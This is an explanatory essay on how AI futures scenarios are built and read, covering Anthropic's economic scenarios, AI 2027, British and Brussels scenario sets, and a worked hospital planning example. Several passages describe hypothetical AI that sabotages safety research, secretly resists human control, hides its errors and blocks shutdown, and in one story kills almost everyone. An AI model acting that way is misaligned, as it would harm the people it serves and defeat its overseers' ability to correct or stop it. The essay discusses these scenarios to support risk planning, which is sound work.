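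Some of the median answers to individual questions differed from the substantial scenario. Respondents expected AI to be more capable than that scenario assumes, handling six of the eight tasks by 2030. But they expected only about half of AI use to replace workers, which is close to the modest scenario's assumption. These differences partly offset each other in the model.

The match also depends on how the researchers converted answers into the model's terms. Answers about the eight listed tasks from workers in cognitive occupations implied that AI would be able to do 71 percent of knowledge work. When asked about their own jobs, the same workers gave a median answer of 27 percent of their hours. With that figure, AI would affect about 17 percent of the economy's tasks (0.27 × 0.62), less than in the modest scenario.

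The survey didn't ask about some of the model's inputs, such as how many new tasks AI will create. The researchers set these to the substantial scenario's values for everyone. Someone whose five answers matched the extreme scenario would therefore get a less extreme result than that scenario's, so opinions may look closer together than they are.

### How a median can land where few people are

Suppose that out of 100 people, 45 predict AI will add 2 percent to GDP, 10 predict 8 percent and 45 predict 30 percent. The median is 8 percent, which matches the substantial scenario almost exactly, although 90 of the 100 expect something close to one of the other two scenarios.

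The real results were less divided, but they varied widely. For the middle half of respondents, implied GDP gains ranged from 3 to 19 percent. Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of respondents had views in line with the extreme scenario. The GDP and unemployment figures come from only 3,259 people, because the researchers needed answers to all five questions. They had asked some respondents about 2027 instead of 2030, and they excluded anyone who was unsure about a question used in the model.

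Opinion was more divided on some questions. About 30 percent of people thought that AI saved no time on a suitable task, while 49 percent thought it cut the time at least in half. Korinek and colleagues report a median saving of about a third. This was not one of the answer options, so they estimated it as a point between "a little less time" and "about half the time" by assuming that answers were spread evenly within each category. People were also divided over whether AI would make a Nobel-level discovery, with 39 percent expecting one by 2030 and 40 percent saying it never would.

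鲍 wrote in *Anthropic又发文*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that most ordinary people's expectations best matched the substantial scenario. The published figures don't support this claim, which may mistake a median for a majority. A respondent's expected GDP gain is closest to the substantial scenario's if it lies between about 5 and 20 percent. The middle half of responses ranged from 3 to 19 percent, which suggests that at most about half of respondents were closest to that scenario.

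### Which scenario made the headlines

Journalists covering the paper did not generally focus on the middle scenario. Brown (2026), in the Axios article *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, began with all three scenarios and gave figures for each. Brown also reported that the scenarios leave out catastrophic risks, recessions and advances in robotics, so the extreme scenario is not the worst that could happen. Brown quoted Peter McCrory, one of the paper's economists, as saying that people have some agency over which future comes about, but did not mention the survey or say that the scenarios have no probabilities.

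Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), an NPR story, left out the substantial scenario. It described a gentle boost to growth and "the other extreme", where nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones. It reported that the authors don't predict which outcome is more likely, but it also said that the average respondent "projects" higher growth, although respondents had made no such projection.

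The same story placed Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark "somewhere in the middle" because he expects AI to improve very fast but spread slowly. Those expectations needn't lead to the substantial scenario.

Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, covered all three scenarios and stated that Anthropic wasn't saying which was more likely. Nolan argued that current data pointed to a slower path, partly because the share of businesses paying for AI had risen by only 0.4 percentage points in August, to 56.1 percent. The extreme scenario does require rapid adoption, but all three scenarios start from the same conditions in mid-2026 and diverge mostly after 2027, so the economy's performance so far is weak evidence of which one is coming.

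Two headlines used numbers from the extreme scenario. Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026) kept the word "could", and its summary mentioned the full range. The Tom's Guide headline began *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* and continued "the economy gets 32% richer while workers get left behind". Headline writers have their own reasons for choosing the most dramatic number, so this coverage of one paper is not evidence of how readers weigh scenarios.

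Anthropic's web page dropped one of the paper's qualifications before journalists were involved. The paper says incomes per person would double every five years if growth of 15 percent continued, but its model stops in 2030. The web page says this growth leads the economy to double every 4.5 years, and Nolan repeated the claim in that unconditional form.

Gizmodo's *Anthropic builds model to predict economy in 2030* took from the model the reassuring message that everything would be fine "in most cases", and criticized the model for leaving out some outcomes. The web page similarly says that unemployment stays within historical ranges "in most scenarios". "Most" means two out of three, and without probabilities that count doesn't show how likely high unemployment is. If Anthropic had split the extreme scenario into two versions, unemployment would have stayed within historical ranges in only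 half of the scenarios.

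## AI scenarios without a middle option

If readers mistake the middle scenario for the forecast, authors could try leaving it out. Three publications from 2025 and 2026 have no scenario called moderate, central or baseline. *AI 2027* tells one story with two endings, while GO-Science in Britain and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, each published five scenarios with distinctive names. Leaving out the middle scenario didn't fully solve the problem, because readers can also infer a forecast from a title or from a scenario's place on a list.

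### One story, two endings

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027* in April through the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI automates first coding and then AI research. China steals the company's leading model early in 2027, and within about a year AI is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. When the AI appears to be sabotaging safety research, a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design, which works.

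Kokotajlo and his co-authors described AI 2027 as their "best guess", said that their goal was predictive accuracy, and denied that it was a recommendation. They produced the race ending by writing the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapping it and starting again. They wrote the slowdown ending afterwards because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

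Eli Lifland, a co-author, gave more reasons for writing two endings in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). He said that describing a success would show which decisions mattered, and that two endings would appeal to more readers. The team also worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. They tried to write a happy ending that didn't depend on solving the safety problem in two or three months, but couldn't make one seem realistic. Lifland agreed that humanity is luckier in the published happy ending than it should expect.

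AI 2027 has two endings, which can suggest even odds, although its authors thought the race ending more likely. Both endings follow the same events up to the vote, including the arrival of superhuman AI in 2027. The second ending therefore shows uncertainty about what people would do with such AI, but not about its arrival date, which many readers focused on.

### A most likely year that is still unlikely

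The story's dates roughly matched Daniel Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) when the team began writing in early 2024. By publication his median had moved from 2027 to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Changing the dates would have taken a lot of work, and the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, so they kept it. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication, and that their medians had been somewhat later.

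These statements are consistent because forecasts of arrival dates usually have a long tail. AI might arrive in two years or in thirty, but it can't arrive before today. The table shows two invented forecasts of this kind.

| AGI arrives in | First forecast | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 10% |
| 2029 | 12% | 7% |
| 2030 | 10% | 10% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 20% |
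| After 2035, or never | 18% | 28% |

In the first forecast, 2027 is the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but there is an 80 percent chance that it won't arrive that year. The cumulative probability is 40 percent by the end of 2028 and 52 percent by the end of 2029, so the median is 2029. The revised forecast moves ten percentage points from 2028 and 2029 to the distant future. This moves the median to 2030, but 2027 is still the most likely year. Anyone who compares the old most likely year with the new median will see a three-year delay, although the median moved by only one year and the most likely year didn't change.

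AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from early 2026, says that The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror mistakenly compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the output of a new model that used median estimates. The newspapers also attributed that output to Kokotajlo, although the estimates were Lifland's. Kokotajlo's own median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. Inc ran a headline saying an expert had predicted AI "Would End Humanity in 2027", but in the AI 2027 story this happens in 2030, and only in one of the endings.

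AI Futures Project concedes it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. In the comments on a forum copy of the post, the project says it contacted each publication and that the only one to respond denied any error.

Lifland told AXRP that the title had contributed more to the focus on the date than the team had anticipated. Some readers were annoyed that 2027 wasn't the team's median forecast. Others, including titotal, found faults in the forecasting model, some of which the team corrected. Lifland still thought that many readers had drawn the right lesson, that AGI could arrive soon.

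Readers had another reason, besides the title, to treat the story as a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post by co-author Scott Alexander, presents it as the sequel to a forecast Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Alexander thought the earlier forecast could pass for a "basically reasonable history of the last four years". A good record is a fair reason to take a new forecast seriously, but it doesn't make one particular year probable.

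People who worry about middle scenarios expect them to make readers give extreme futures too little weight. *AI 2027* seems to have had the opposite effect on some journalists, who took its authors to be more confident in an extreme future than they actually were.

### Why the most likely story is too calm

Lifland also described a problem with any attempt to write down the most likely future. If each month has a 3 percent chance of some very strange event, a writer who always chooses the most likely next month will never include one. But over 30 months, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60 percent, so the story is likely to be calmer than the real future. Lifland thought his team had probably included too few strange events, though each extra one would have given critics another improbable detail to attack.

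A middle scenario written by extending current trends could have the same problem. If it leaves out every surprise because each one is unlikely, it describes an unusually uneventful future.

Adding details also makes a story less likely to come true in full, as in Linstone's example of a scenario with 20 events. The team had to choose its AI's goals, for instance, and Lifland recalled giving their choice a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

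### New forecasts and a recommended plan

The project's forecasts have since moved earlier again. They now centre on an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using it for coding. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for its arrival from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The summer's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. It estimated that AI had progressed at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the speed in *AI 2027*. At 75 percent of that speed, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent, in early 2028. The forecasts still allow for much later dates, and one of the three forecasters gave a 20 percent chance that the automated coder would arrive after January 2035.

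The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also clarifies that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it down. The forecasters had not previously made clear whether they assumed this. Readers who overlook this assumption will expect AI too early if there is a real chance of a slowdown.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* presents a different kind of scenario, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The title also identifies the scenario as a plan. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* reports that the project released *AI 2040* on July 9, 2026, and that it also covers Plans B, C, D and S, with the authors' odds.

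The new title makes the purpose clearer, but it changes the meaning of the year from when the authors thought AGI was most likely to when superintelligence would arrive if governments followed their advice. Someone who saw only the two titles could conclude that the forecast had become 13 years later.

### Five futures for British officials

GO-Science built its five scenarios from six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, how widely companies and countries share in developing and using the best systems, how secure AI is, how much people adopt it, how many workers it displaces, and how far countries cooperate. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty.

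| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A score of 1 represents the lowest plausible outcome for 2030, so even in Slow Burn, AI is much more capable than today and writes nearly all code. In Take-Off, the leading AI has secretly developed the goal of resisting human control and now runs critical systems.

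GO-Science did not choose these futures for their probability. For the original 2023 set, it took the two extremes of each of five uncertainties and combined them in every possible way, which gave 32 scenarios. It removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The 2026 version updates that set and adds Augmented Growth, partly to balance risks with opportunities.

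Some of the earlier scenario names were emotionally loaded. "AI Disappoints" is now "Slow Burn", "AI Wild West" is "Open Frontier", and "AI on a Knife Edge" is "Take-Off". The new names are more neutral, although "Augmented Growth" still sounds more attractive than the others.

GO-Science says likelihoods are "outside the scope" of the exercise. It gives no specific reason, but argues more generally that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty. The design would also make probabilities hard to interpret. The scenarios leave out any policy response by the British government, so a percentage would describe a world in which it did nothing new. The percentages also wouldn't have to add up to 100, because the real future may combine several scenarios or move from one to another.

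The guidance recommends three exercises, none of which requires officials to decide which scenario is most likely. In backcasting, officials choose the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In stress testing, they test a policy against all five scenarios, note where it fails, and look for actions that help in more than one scenario. In the third, they ask what a shock would do, such as the failure of a safety check they had relied on.

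### Which scenario is in the middle?

The set does have a middle in terms of speed, because GO-Science groups the scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are both in the "continued" group, which readers could easily take for the forecast.

However, these two scenarios would affect British workers very differently. In Augmented Growth, AI mostly helps people do their jobs, and unemployment is stable. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels and most of the profits go abroad. A reader who knows that progress will continue still doesn't know which of these to expect.

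Which scenario falls in the middle also depends on which uncertainty is being scored. Open Frontier has the middle score for both labour displacement and global cooperation, but one of the two lowest scores for capability. Augmented Growth is third on the list of five, but it has the highest scores for security and cooperation, so a reader who picked it because of its position would be choosing an unusually hopeful future.

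This makes it harder to settle on a middle scenario without thinking about what it contains. Readers may still simplify the set. Aldane (2026) gave the intended use in the headline, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, but described the five as a range from slow progress to take-off, which puts them back on a single scale.

### From 512 combinations to five

Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes its five scenarios as ranging "from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion". They are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings. It organises the scenarios around two questions: whether AI research by AI leads to rapid progress, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop the most advanced systems.

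The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that might affect major decisions and narrowed them to nine that were as independent of one another as possible. These include whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether countries sign a binding safety agreement. Each is a yes-or-no question, so there are 2⁹, or 512, combinations.

The researchers then discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, they ruled out an arms race without automated AI research because they doubted that governments would otherwise see AI as such a high security priority. Excluding one pairing of values for two of the nine factors eliminates 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. The researchers grouped the rest into about ten stories and revised them with the help of 20 outside experts and the centre's senior fellows. Arms Race at first led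 only to acute conflict, but the researchers added a second ending after reviewers argued that a long stand-off was also possible.

The researchers left out a world with powerful, freely downloadable AI and no large-scale misuse because misuse mattered more for policy, "not because it is unlikely." People often assume that the range of options reflects what informed authors expect, as they did with the television scales. Here, that assumption would lead them to overestimate the chance of misuse.

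The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods for its scenarios but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to understand each future and the decisions leading to it rather than judge which was more probable. Its summary does comment on the probability of the futures it left out, stating that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely" and that there is no business-as-usual scenario.

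Its five scenarios can also be ranked by how fast the computing power used for the largest AI training run initially grows. The centre assumes that it grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau, 3-fold in Big AI, 3.25-fold in both Diplomacy and Arms Race, and 3.5-fold in Take-off. Diplomacy and Arms Race are in the middle, but China invades Taiwan in one of the Arms Race endings, so a scenario in the middle of this ranking isn't necessarily moderate.

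Slow AI progress isn't necessarily safe. In one Plateau ending, people remove the safeguards from a freely available model, and automated attacks overwhelm retailers and local governments. The British Open Frontier scenario also combines slower progress with serious harm. Giving each scenario two endings helps readers separate the speed of AI progress from its consequences, which they might easily confuse in a set of slow, moderate and rapid scenarios.

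Five scenarios can create a new middle, but authors can make it less comfortable to choose by varying more than one thing. This is a judgment about the designs, as neither publisher seems to have tested which scenarios readers favour.

### A story to grade or futures to plan for

Readers who treat the five British scenarios as equally likely give Take-Off a 20 percent chance. Those who divide the probability equally among the three speeds of progress give it 33 percent. GO-Science doesn't endorse either figure. Someone who takes *AI 2027* as the forecast would give a similar future most of the probability, which is a larger error if its authors thought 2027 had perhaps a one-in-five chance.

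Without probabilities, both sets of five are better suited to finding out where a plan would fail than to dividing a budget.

One advantage of a single dated story over a set of scenarios is that people can check it. *AI 2027* made specific claims, so its team compared them with events and estimated that reality was moving at 70 to 90 percent of the story's speed. The team also noted that China didn't seem to have consolidated its AI projects, which it does by mid-2026 in the story. GO-Science's scenarios would be much harder to prove wrong, because GO-Science expects the real future to contain elements of all of them.

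Much of the confusion about *AI 2027* might have been avoided without changing the story. If its first page had given the probability of AGI by the end of 2027 and the authors' median dates, journalists would have had the right figures to compare.

### What officials have done with them

The clearest example of official use is by Britain's health department, which adapted the GO-Science scenarios to examine health and social care. It assumed AI would be highly capable and chose three of the five scenarios: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It then extended them further into the future to test more extreme conditions, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about whether the results were credible.

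GO-Science reports that departments have used its scenarios widely since the first set, but the health case doesn't identify any policy that changed as a result. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when writing *AI 2027*, and AI Futures Project's *About Us* has a form for people who want to run the exercise or have the group run it for them. Neither the exercises nor the form shows whether officials have used the story in their work. There seems to be no published case of a government using the Centre for Future Generations scenarios.

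Officials who consult all three publications are not getting three independent opinions. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the experts who reviewed the Centre for Future Generations scenarios, which also used *AI 2027*'s estimates of computing power as an upper limit. At least two people advised both that centre and GO-Science.

The health department chose three scenarios, and even the one with the middle score for labour displacement, Transformation Economy, has recession-level unemployment. But the department dropped both scenarios in which AI progress slows, so the exercise did not test how its plans would cope with Open Frontier, where cyberattacks disrupt critical infrastructure despite the slowdown.

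## Building an AI risk scenario exercise that keeps extremes in view

An organisation that wants its staff to take extreme AI futures seriously needs an exercise with more than one severe scenario, a decision for the scenarios to inform, and some protection against giving vivid disasters too much weight. Adding a single worst case is not enough. British officials did this for pandemics for years before Covid-19, but their worst case described the wrong disease. Most of the steps in building a better exercise cost little, though the evidence for most of them is indirect. Researchers could fill the largest gap in that evidence for a few thousand pounds.

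### Britain's reasonable worst case

Before Covid-19, the British government's risk assessments used a single "reasonable worst-case scenario" to represent each group of similar risks. Two of these scenarios concerned infectious disease. In the 2014 assessment, one was an influenza pandemic that would kill 750,000 people and affect half the population, and the other was a new disease other than flu that would kill 200 people and harm 2,000 more. Officials based the smaller scenario on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that did not spread far enough to cause a pandemic.

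Covid-19 was caused by a coronavirus, like SARS, but spread on the scale of pandemic flu. Neither scenario described that combination. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, calls this omission a "fundamental error" because recent coronavirus outbreaks had made such a pandemic foreseeable. Officials had assumed that flu could stand for every pandemic, so they gave too little thought to what a different disease would require. In the 2019 version of the smaller scenario, basic contact tracing was enough to control the outbreak, and planners did not consider how they would trace contacts in a pandemic. For years the assessments also referred to a national plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan but never received it, and doubts that it existed.

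The flu scenario left out anything the government might do to slow the disease, because the effect was hard to predict. Matt Hancock, a former health secretary, told the Inquiry that the published risk register had assumed large numbers of people would fall ill and had not mentioned preventing it. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist, traced this failure to the scenario, which described a largely uncontrolled outbreak.

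Knowing the worst case didn't make ministers act quickly either. Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, said in a statement on its *Module 2 Report* that all four UK governments knew up to 80 percent of people could be infected in the reasonable worst case, yet February 2020 was "a lost month". Mark Sedwill, the country's top civil servant at the time, thought the government had focused too much on how likely the worst case was and too little on what was likely to happen, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. If he is right, debating one extreme scenario distracted officials from a likely one that already justified action.

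The Inquiry recommended that the UK's governments stop relying on single reasonable worst cases, assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, and consider how to prevent emergencies as well as cope with them. It also recommended giving likelihood less weight when deciding what to plan for. Katharine Hammond, who had run the office responsible for the assessments, objected that the office lacked the capacity to produce several pandemic scenarios. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) adds that governments should keep planning for several scenarios during an emergency as well as before it.

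In its January 2025 reply, the UK Government (2025) agreed not to base planning on a single reasonable worst case, but kept such scenarios as the benchmark for capabilities that would help in any emergency. It promised to show alternative scenarios more prominently and to pilot an assessment by 2026 that considers how prepared the country is for a risk rather than how likely the risk is. In an update, the UK Government (2025) reported that work on the pilot had started by June and that a review of the methodology would begin late that year. In its July progress report, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026), the Scottish Government said it expects Scotland's next risk assessment by late 2027.

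General capabilities are valuable, but they don't replace preparation for specific kinds of disaster. Hospital beds help in any pandemic, but they can't substitute for a testing system. Staff who can work without computers would help a hospital through any AI failure, but they might not know how to remove an AI system that resists being shut down.

### Eight steps and what they cost

| Step | Support | Cost |
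|---|---|---|
| Choose the decision that the exercise will inform | Practitioners' advice | The set is less useful for other decisions |
| Put speed of progress and quality of outcome on separate scales | Sound logic, but no direct test | More scenarios to write and read |
| Give the scenarios neutral names | Experiments on related wording | The names are harder to remember |
| Give every scenario equal length and detail | Experiments on how detail affects judged probability | Very unlikely futures may seem more probable |
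| State what lies outside the set | Experiments on answer scales and missing categories | A few sentences |
| State probabilities or explain their absence | Practitioners disagree | Forecasters' time |
| Vary the order of the scenarios | Strong evidence for numerical anchors, weak for scenarios | Several versions of the document |
| Ask what people would do in each scenario before asking which is likeliest | One related experiment | A longer session |

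Suppose a group of 12 hospitals wants to prepare for AI developments up to the end of 2030, and a consultant supplies this invented set:

| Scenario | Description |
|---|---|
| Optimistic | AI transforms care and waiting lists disappear. |
| Realistic | AI agents take over more routine work, such as letters, bookings and prescription checks. Staff need retraining, and mistakes sometimes delay treatment, but the hospitals adapt and costs fall slightly. |
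| Pessimistic | AI gets out of control, with catastrophic results. |

It isn't clear what decision the hospitals should use this exercise to make. When the Centre for Future Generations built its five AI scenarios, it first looked for factors that could change a major decision, such as where to direct billions in AI investment. The hospitals could choose a smaller decision, such as how many staff and offline systems to keep so that they can treat patients without AI. The scenarios would then have to describe how long AI is unavailable, how many hospitals lose it, and what happens to patients.

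The consultant's set also has only one scale, from good to bad, and the reader can't tell how capable AI is in the optimistic or pessimistic future. The Centre for Future Generations kept these matters apart by asking whether AI can greatly speed up AI research and, as a separate question, whether anyone knows how to make very capable AI share its developers' goals. The hospitals can ask two simpler questions:

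- By the end of 2030, do AI agents adjust most prescriptions without a person checking?
- By then, has an AI-related failure stopped normal care at half or more of the hospitals for at least a week?

There are four combinations of answers, and they cover every possibility. The rewritten set has one scenario for each.

| Name | Agents adjust most prescriptions? | Widespread failure? | What happens |
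|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | No | No | AI agents write letters and book appointments, and staff check most of their work. In 2029 a faulty update stops the agents at one hospital for two days. Staff book by phone. The hospital postpones 300 operations, and no patient comes to serious harm. |
| Hazel | No | Yes | AI agents write letters and book appointments, and staff check most of their work. In 2029 criminals use a freely available AI to attack the shared booking system, which fails at all 12 hospitals for three weeks. They postpone 20,000 operations, and 60 patients die. |
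| Maple | Yes | No | AI agents run the wards' schedules and adjust most prescriptions without a person checking. In 2029 a faulty update leads the agents at one hospital to order wrong doses for two days. Pharmacists notice. The hospital postpones 300 operations, and two patients die. |
| Rowan | Yes | Yes | AI agents run the wards' schedules and adjust most prescriptions without a person checking. In 2029 the agents at all 12 hospitals begin hiding their errors and blocking attempts to shut them down. Removing them takes three weeks. The hospitals postpone 35,000 operations, and 900 patients die. |

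Two scales with two levels each produce no middle scenario. They also produce two severe scenarios, which need different preparation. Offline booking would help in Hazel. In Rowan, the hospitals would also need a way to cut off the agents even if the agents tried to block it. Planners who had taken Hazel as their only worst case would have missed this need, much as British planners overlooked the possibility of a pandemic that wasn't flu.

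In the consultant's set, the realistic scenario had 30 words, and the scenarios on either side of it had seven and eight. People tend to find an event more probable when they read more detail about it, so the length alone may have favoured the realistic scenario. The realistic scenario also gave readers more to plan with, because "catastrophic results" is too vague to prepare for. Each new scenario has 43 to 47 words and gives the cause, the duration and the harm.

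The scenarios are now named after trees, which have no obvious connection with probability or with good and bad outcomes. The evidence that such wording matters comes from related tasks. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) gave 264 English-speaking graduates diagrams of the forces that affect house prices and Covid-19 deaths. Participants then gave a high and a low future value for each, with one group asked for "surprising" values, another for "plausible" ones and a third for "probable" ones.

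The median house price at the time was about £264,000. People who saw a simple diagram gave high and low prices that were, on average, £174,000 apart for "surprising", £100,000 for "plausible" and £66,000 for "probable". With a more complex diagram, the gaps were £213,000, £83,000 and £85,000. The gap between high and low estimates of deaths was also widest for "surprising", but the answers varied so much that a few enormous ones may have produced most of the difference.

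These results show that a single word can change which futures people consider. They don't show that people thought extreme prices were more likely, because a request for a surprising price invites an unusual answer. Participants also interpreted "plausible" and "probable" in similar ways, which is a problem for writers who call a scenario plausible to avoid implying that it is probable.

The last change is to add a note about what the scenarios leave out. The hospitals might write: "These scenarios leave out AI's benefits to patients, failures that begin with a national blackout, and disasters so large that our plans would make no difference. We left them out because they don't affect this decision. We are not suggesting that they are unlikely." Without such a note, readers may assume that Rowan is the worst future the authors can imagine. An exercise about human extinction would need a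 different decision, such as whether a government should license the training of more powerful models.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Scenario planners have argued since the 1970s about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. Ian Wilson's team at General Electric gave rough probabilities to its early scenarios, while Pierre Wack's team at Shell refused to. Wilson later stopped assigning probabilities. Millett quotes a colleague's recollection that Wack considered probability analysis "an enemy to thinking".

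The best argument against assigning probabilities to scenarios is that they make one scenario look like the forecast. Planners may then neglect the least likely scenarios, which can be the most threatening. Teams also seldom agree on a scenario's probability, even though they can usually agree that it is plausible.

Millett's best argument for assigning probabilities is that people don't treat scenarios equally even when told to. In his experience of more than 100 projects, teams and executives were drawn to the scenarios they found most interesting, which typically reflected the company's culture and wishful thinking. Having to state probabilities made them consider likely futures they would rather have dismissed, and explain their judgments so that colleagues could criticise them. Millett had an interest in this view, since he spent years working on software that builds scenarios from probabilities.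 But readers of the climate scenarios also chose favourites when no probabilities were given, which supports his argument.

Derbyshire and colleagues also object that a low probability may reflect a lack of knowledge rather than good evidence that an event is unlikely, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. This is a serious problem for AI because nobody has long experience with the systems. But it is a better reason to publish the evidence with the number than to withhold the number.

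Much of the disagreement comes from using probabilities for two purposes. Likelihood should count for little when planners choose which scenarios to include, as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended, because an unlikely disaster can still be worth preparing for. But they have to judge likelihood when they divide a budget, since spending the same amount on every scenario treats them all as equally important. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* likewise argues for combining the two approaches.

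A workable compromise is to publish ranges from several named forecasters. Each gives the lowest and highest probability they would be willing to defend, with a few sentences of reasons. Here are invented ranges for the hospitals:

| Scenario | Safety director | AI researcher | Insurance analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 55–70% | 25–40% | 45–60% |
| Hazel | 5–10% | 5–15% | 10–20% |
| Maple | 20–30% | 35–50% | 20–35% |
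| Rowan | 1–4% | 10–20% | 3–8% |

These probabilities apply to the answers to the two questions, not to the stories. The figures for Rowan cover every future in which agents adjust most prescriptions and a widespread failure occurs, whatever causes it. The story itself, in which agents hide their errors in 2029, is much less likely.

In a 2018 briefing for Hancock, British officials put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3 percent a year and then gave 750,000 deaths as the impact of the reasonable worst case. The 3 percent was the chance of any flu pandemic, but a busy minister could easily have read it as the chance of 750,000 deaths.

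The forecasters may not need to agree. If the backup staff and systems cost £10 million and would prevent £200 million of harm in any widespread failure, they are worth buying when the chance of such a failure is above 5 percent (10 ÷ 200). The combined chance of Hazel and Rowan is 6 to 14 percent for the safety director, 15 to 35 percent for the AI researcher and 13 to 28 percent for the insurance analyst. All three should therefore support the purchase, although their figures for Rowan range from 1 to 20 percent. If the backup cost £40 million, the threshold would be 20 percent, and the hospitals would have to find out why the forecasters disagree.

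Publishing each forecaster's range also avoids a single central number that readers could treat as the official forecast. Using probabilities takes time, and Millett advises it only where the team has enough time and is comfortable with the idea. A team that decides against probabilities should explain why and state whether it considers the scenarios equally likely, since many readers will otherwise assume that it does.

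### Running the session

Each participant or table should receive the four scenarios in a different random order. Otherwise everyone may compare the later scenarios with the same first one. Randomizing the order is easy on a screen and only slightly harder on paper.

Participants then spend the same amount of time on each scenario and answer three questions about it. What could we do now to prevent this? What would we do on the first day? What would we wish we had bought? The first question is included because British planners treated illness and death on a huge scale as something to cope with rather than prevent. When participants have answered for all four scenarios, they look for actions that help in several, and only afterwards ask which scenario is most likely.

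This order is based on the planners' experience that people lose interest in the other scenarios once they have picked the most likely one. The closest experimental evidence is the fishery study by Gong and colleagues, in which scenarios drew more attention to the worst cases than forecasts did. Nobody seems to have compared the two orders of questions directly.

Spending half an hour on Rowan will also make it easier to imagine, so participants may come to think it more likely than they have reason to. *Simulation Trials vs. Scenarios* quotes a warning that scenario analysis "grossly overestimates the probability of the scenarios that come to mind". This is a critic's opinion rather than an experimental result, but it fits Tetlock's finding that experts' probabilities added up to more than 100 percent after scenario exercises. Partition dependence would also raise participants' estimates,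 because an even split among four scenarios gives Rowan 25 percent, more than any of the forecasters gave it.

Overweighting an extreme scenario can waste money. If the true chance of a widespread failure were 3 percent, the £10 million backup would prevent only £6 million of harm on average. Participants who left the session believing the chance was 12 percent would still buy it, and the hospitals would have £10 million less to spend on patients.

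One protection is to collect published probabilities from forecasters outside the session. At the end, participants give their own probabilities, adjusted to add up to 100 percent, and compare them with the forecasters' ranges. Someone who gives Rowan 30 percent then has to explain what the forecasters missed. They may have a good reason, such as a weakness in the hospitals' systems that only a nurse would know about. If their only reason is that the story was frightening, they should lower the figure.

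The session has worked if participants know what they would do in Rowan and put its probability close to the forecasters' estimate, even if most of them still expect Alder. The hospitals shouldn't judge it by how worried people are afterwards.

### The missing experiment

None of this shows whether the word "realistic" distorts readers' judgment of AI scenarios. Testing this would require three scenarios, since the label usually goes to the middle one. Researchers could write a mild, a middle and a severe future for the hospitals, equal in length and detail. Every reader would see the same texts, the same evidence and the same statement that forecasters give the mild scenario a 25 percent probability, the middle one 60 percent and the severe one 15 percent.

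The researchers would then randomize the middle scenario's name and position independently. Half the readers would see it called "Realistic", and the other half would see it named after a tree. The other two scenarios would always have tree names. Half the readers would see the middle scenario printed between the other two, and half would see it first or last.

| | Middle scenario printed second | Middle scenario printed first or last |
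|---|---|---|
| "Realistic" | 250 readers | 250 readers |
| Tree name | 250 readers | 250 readers |

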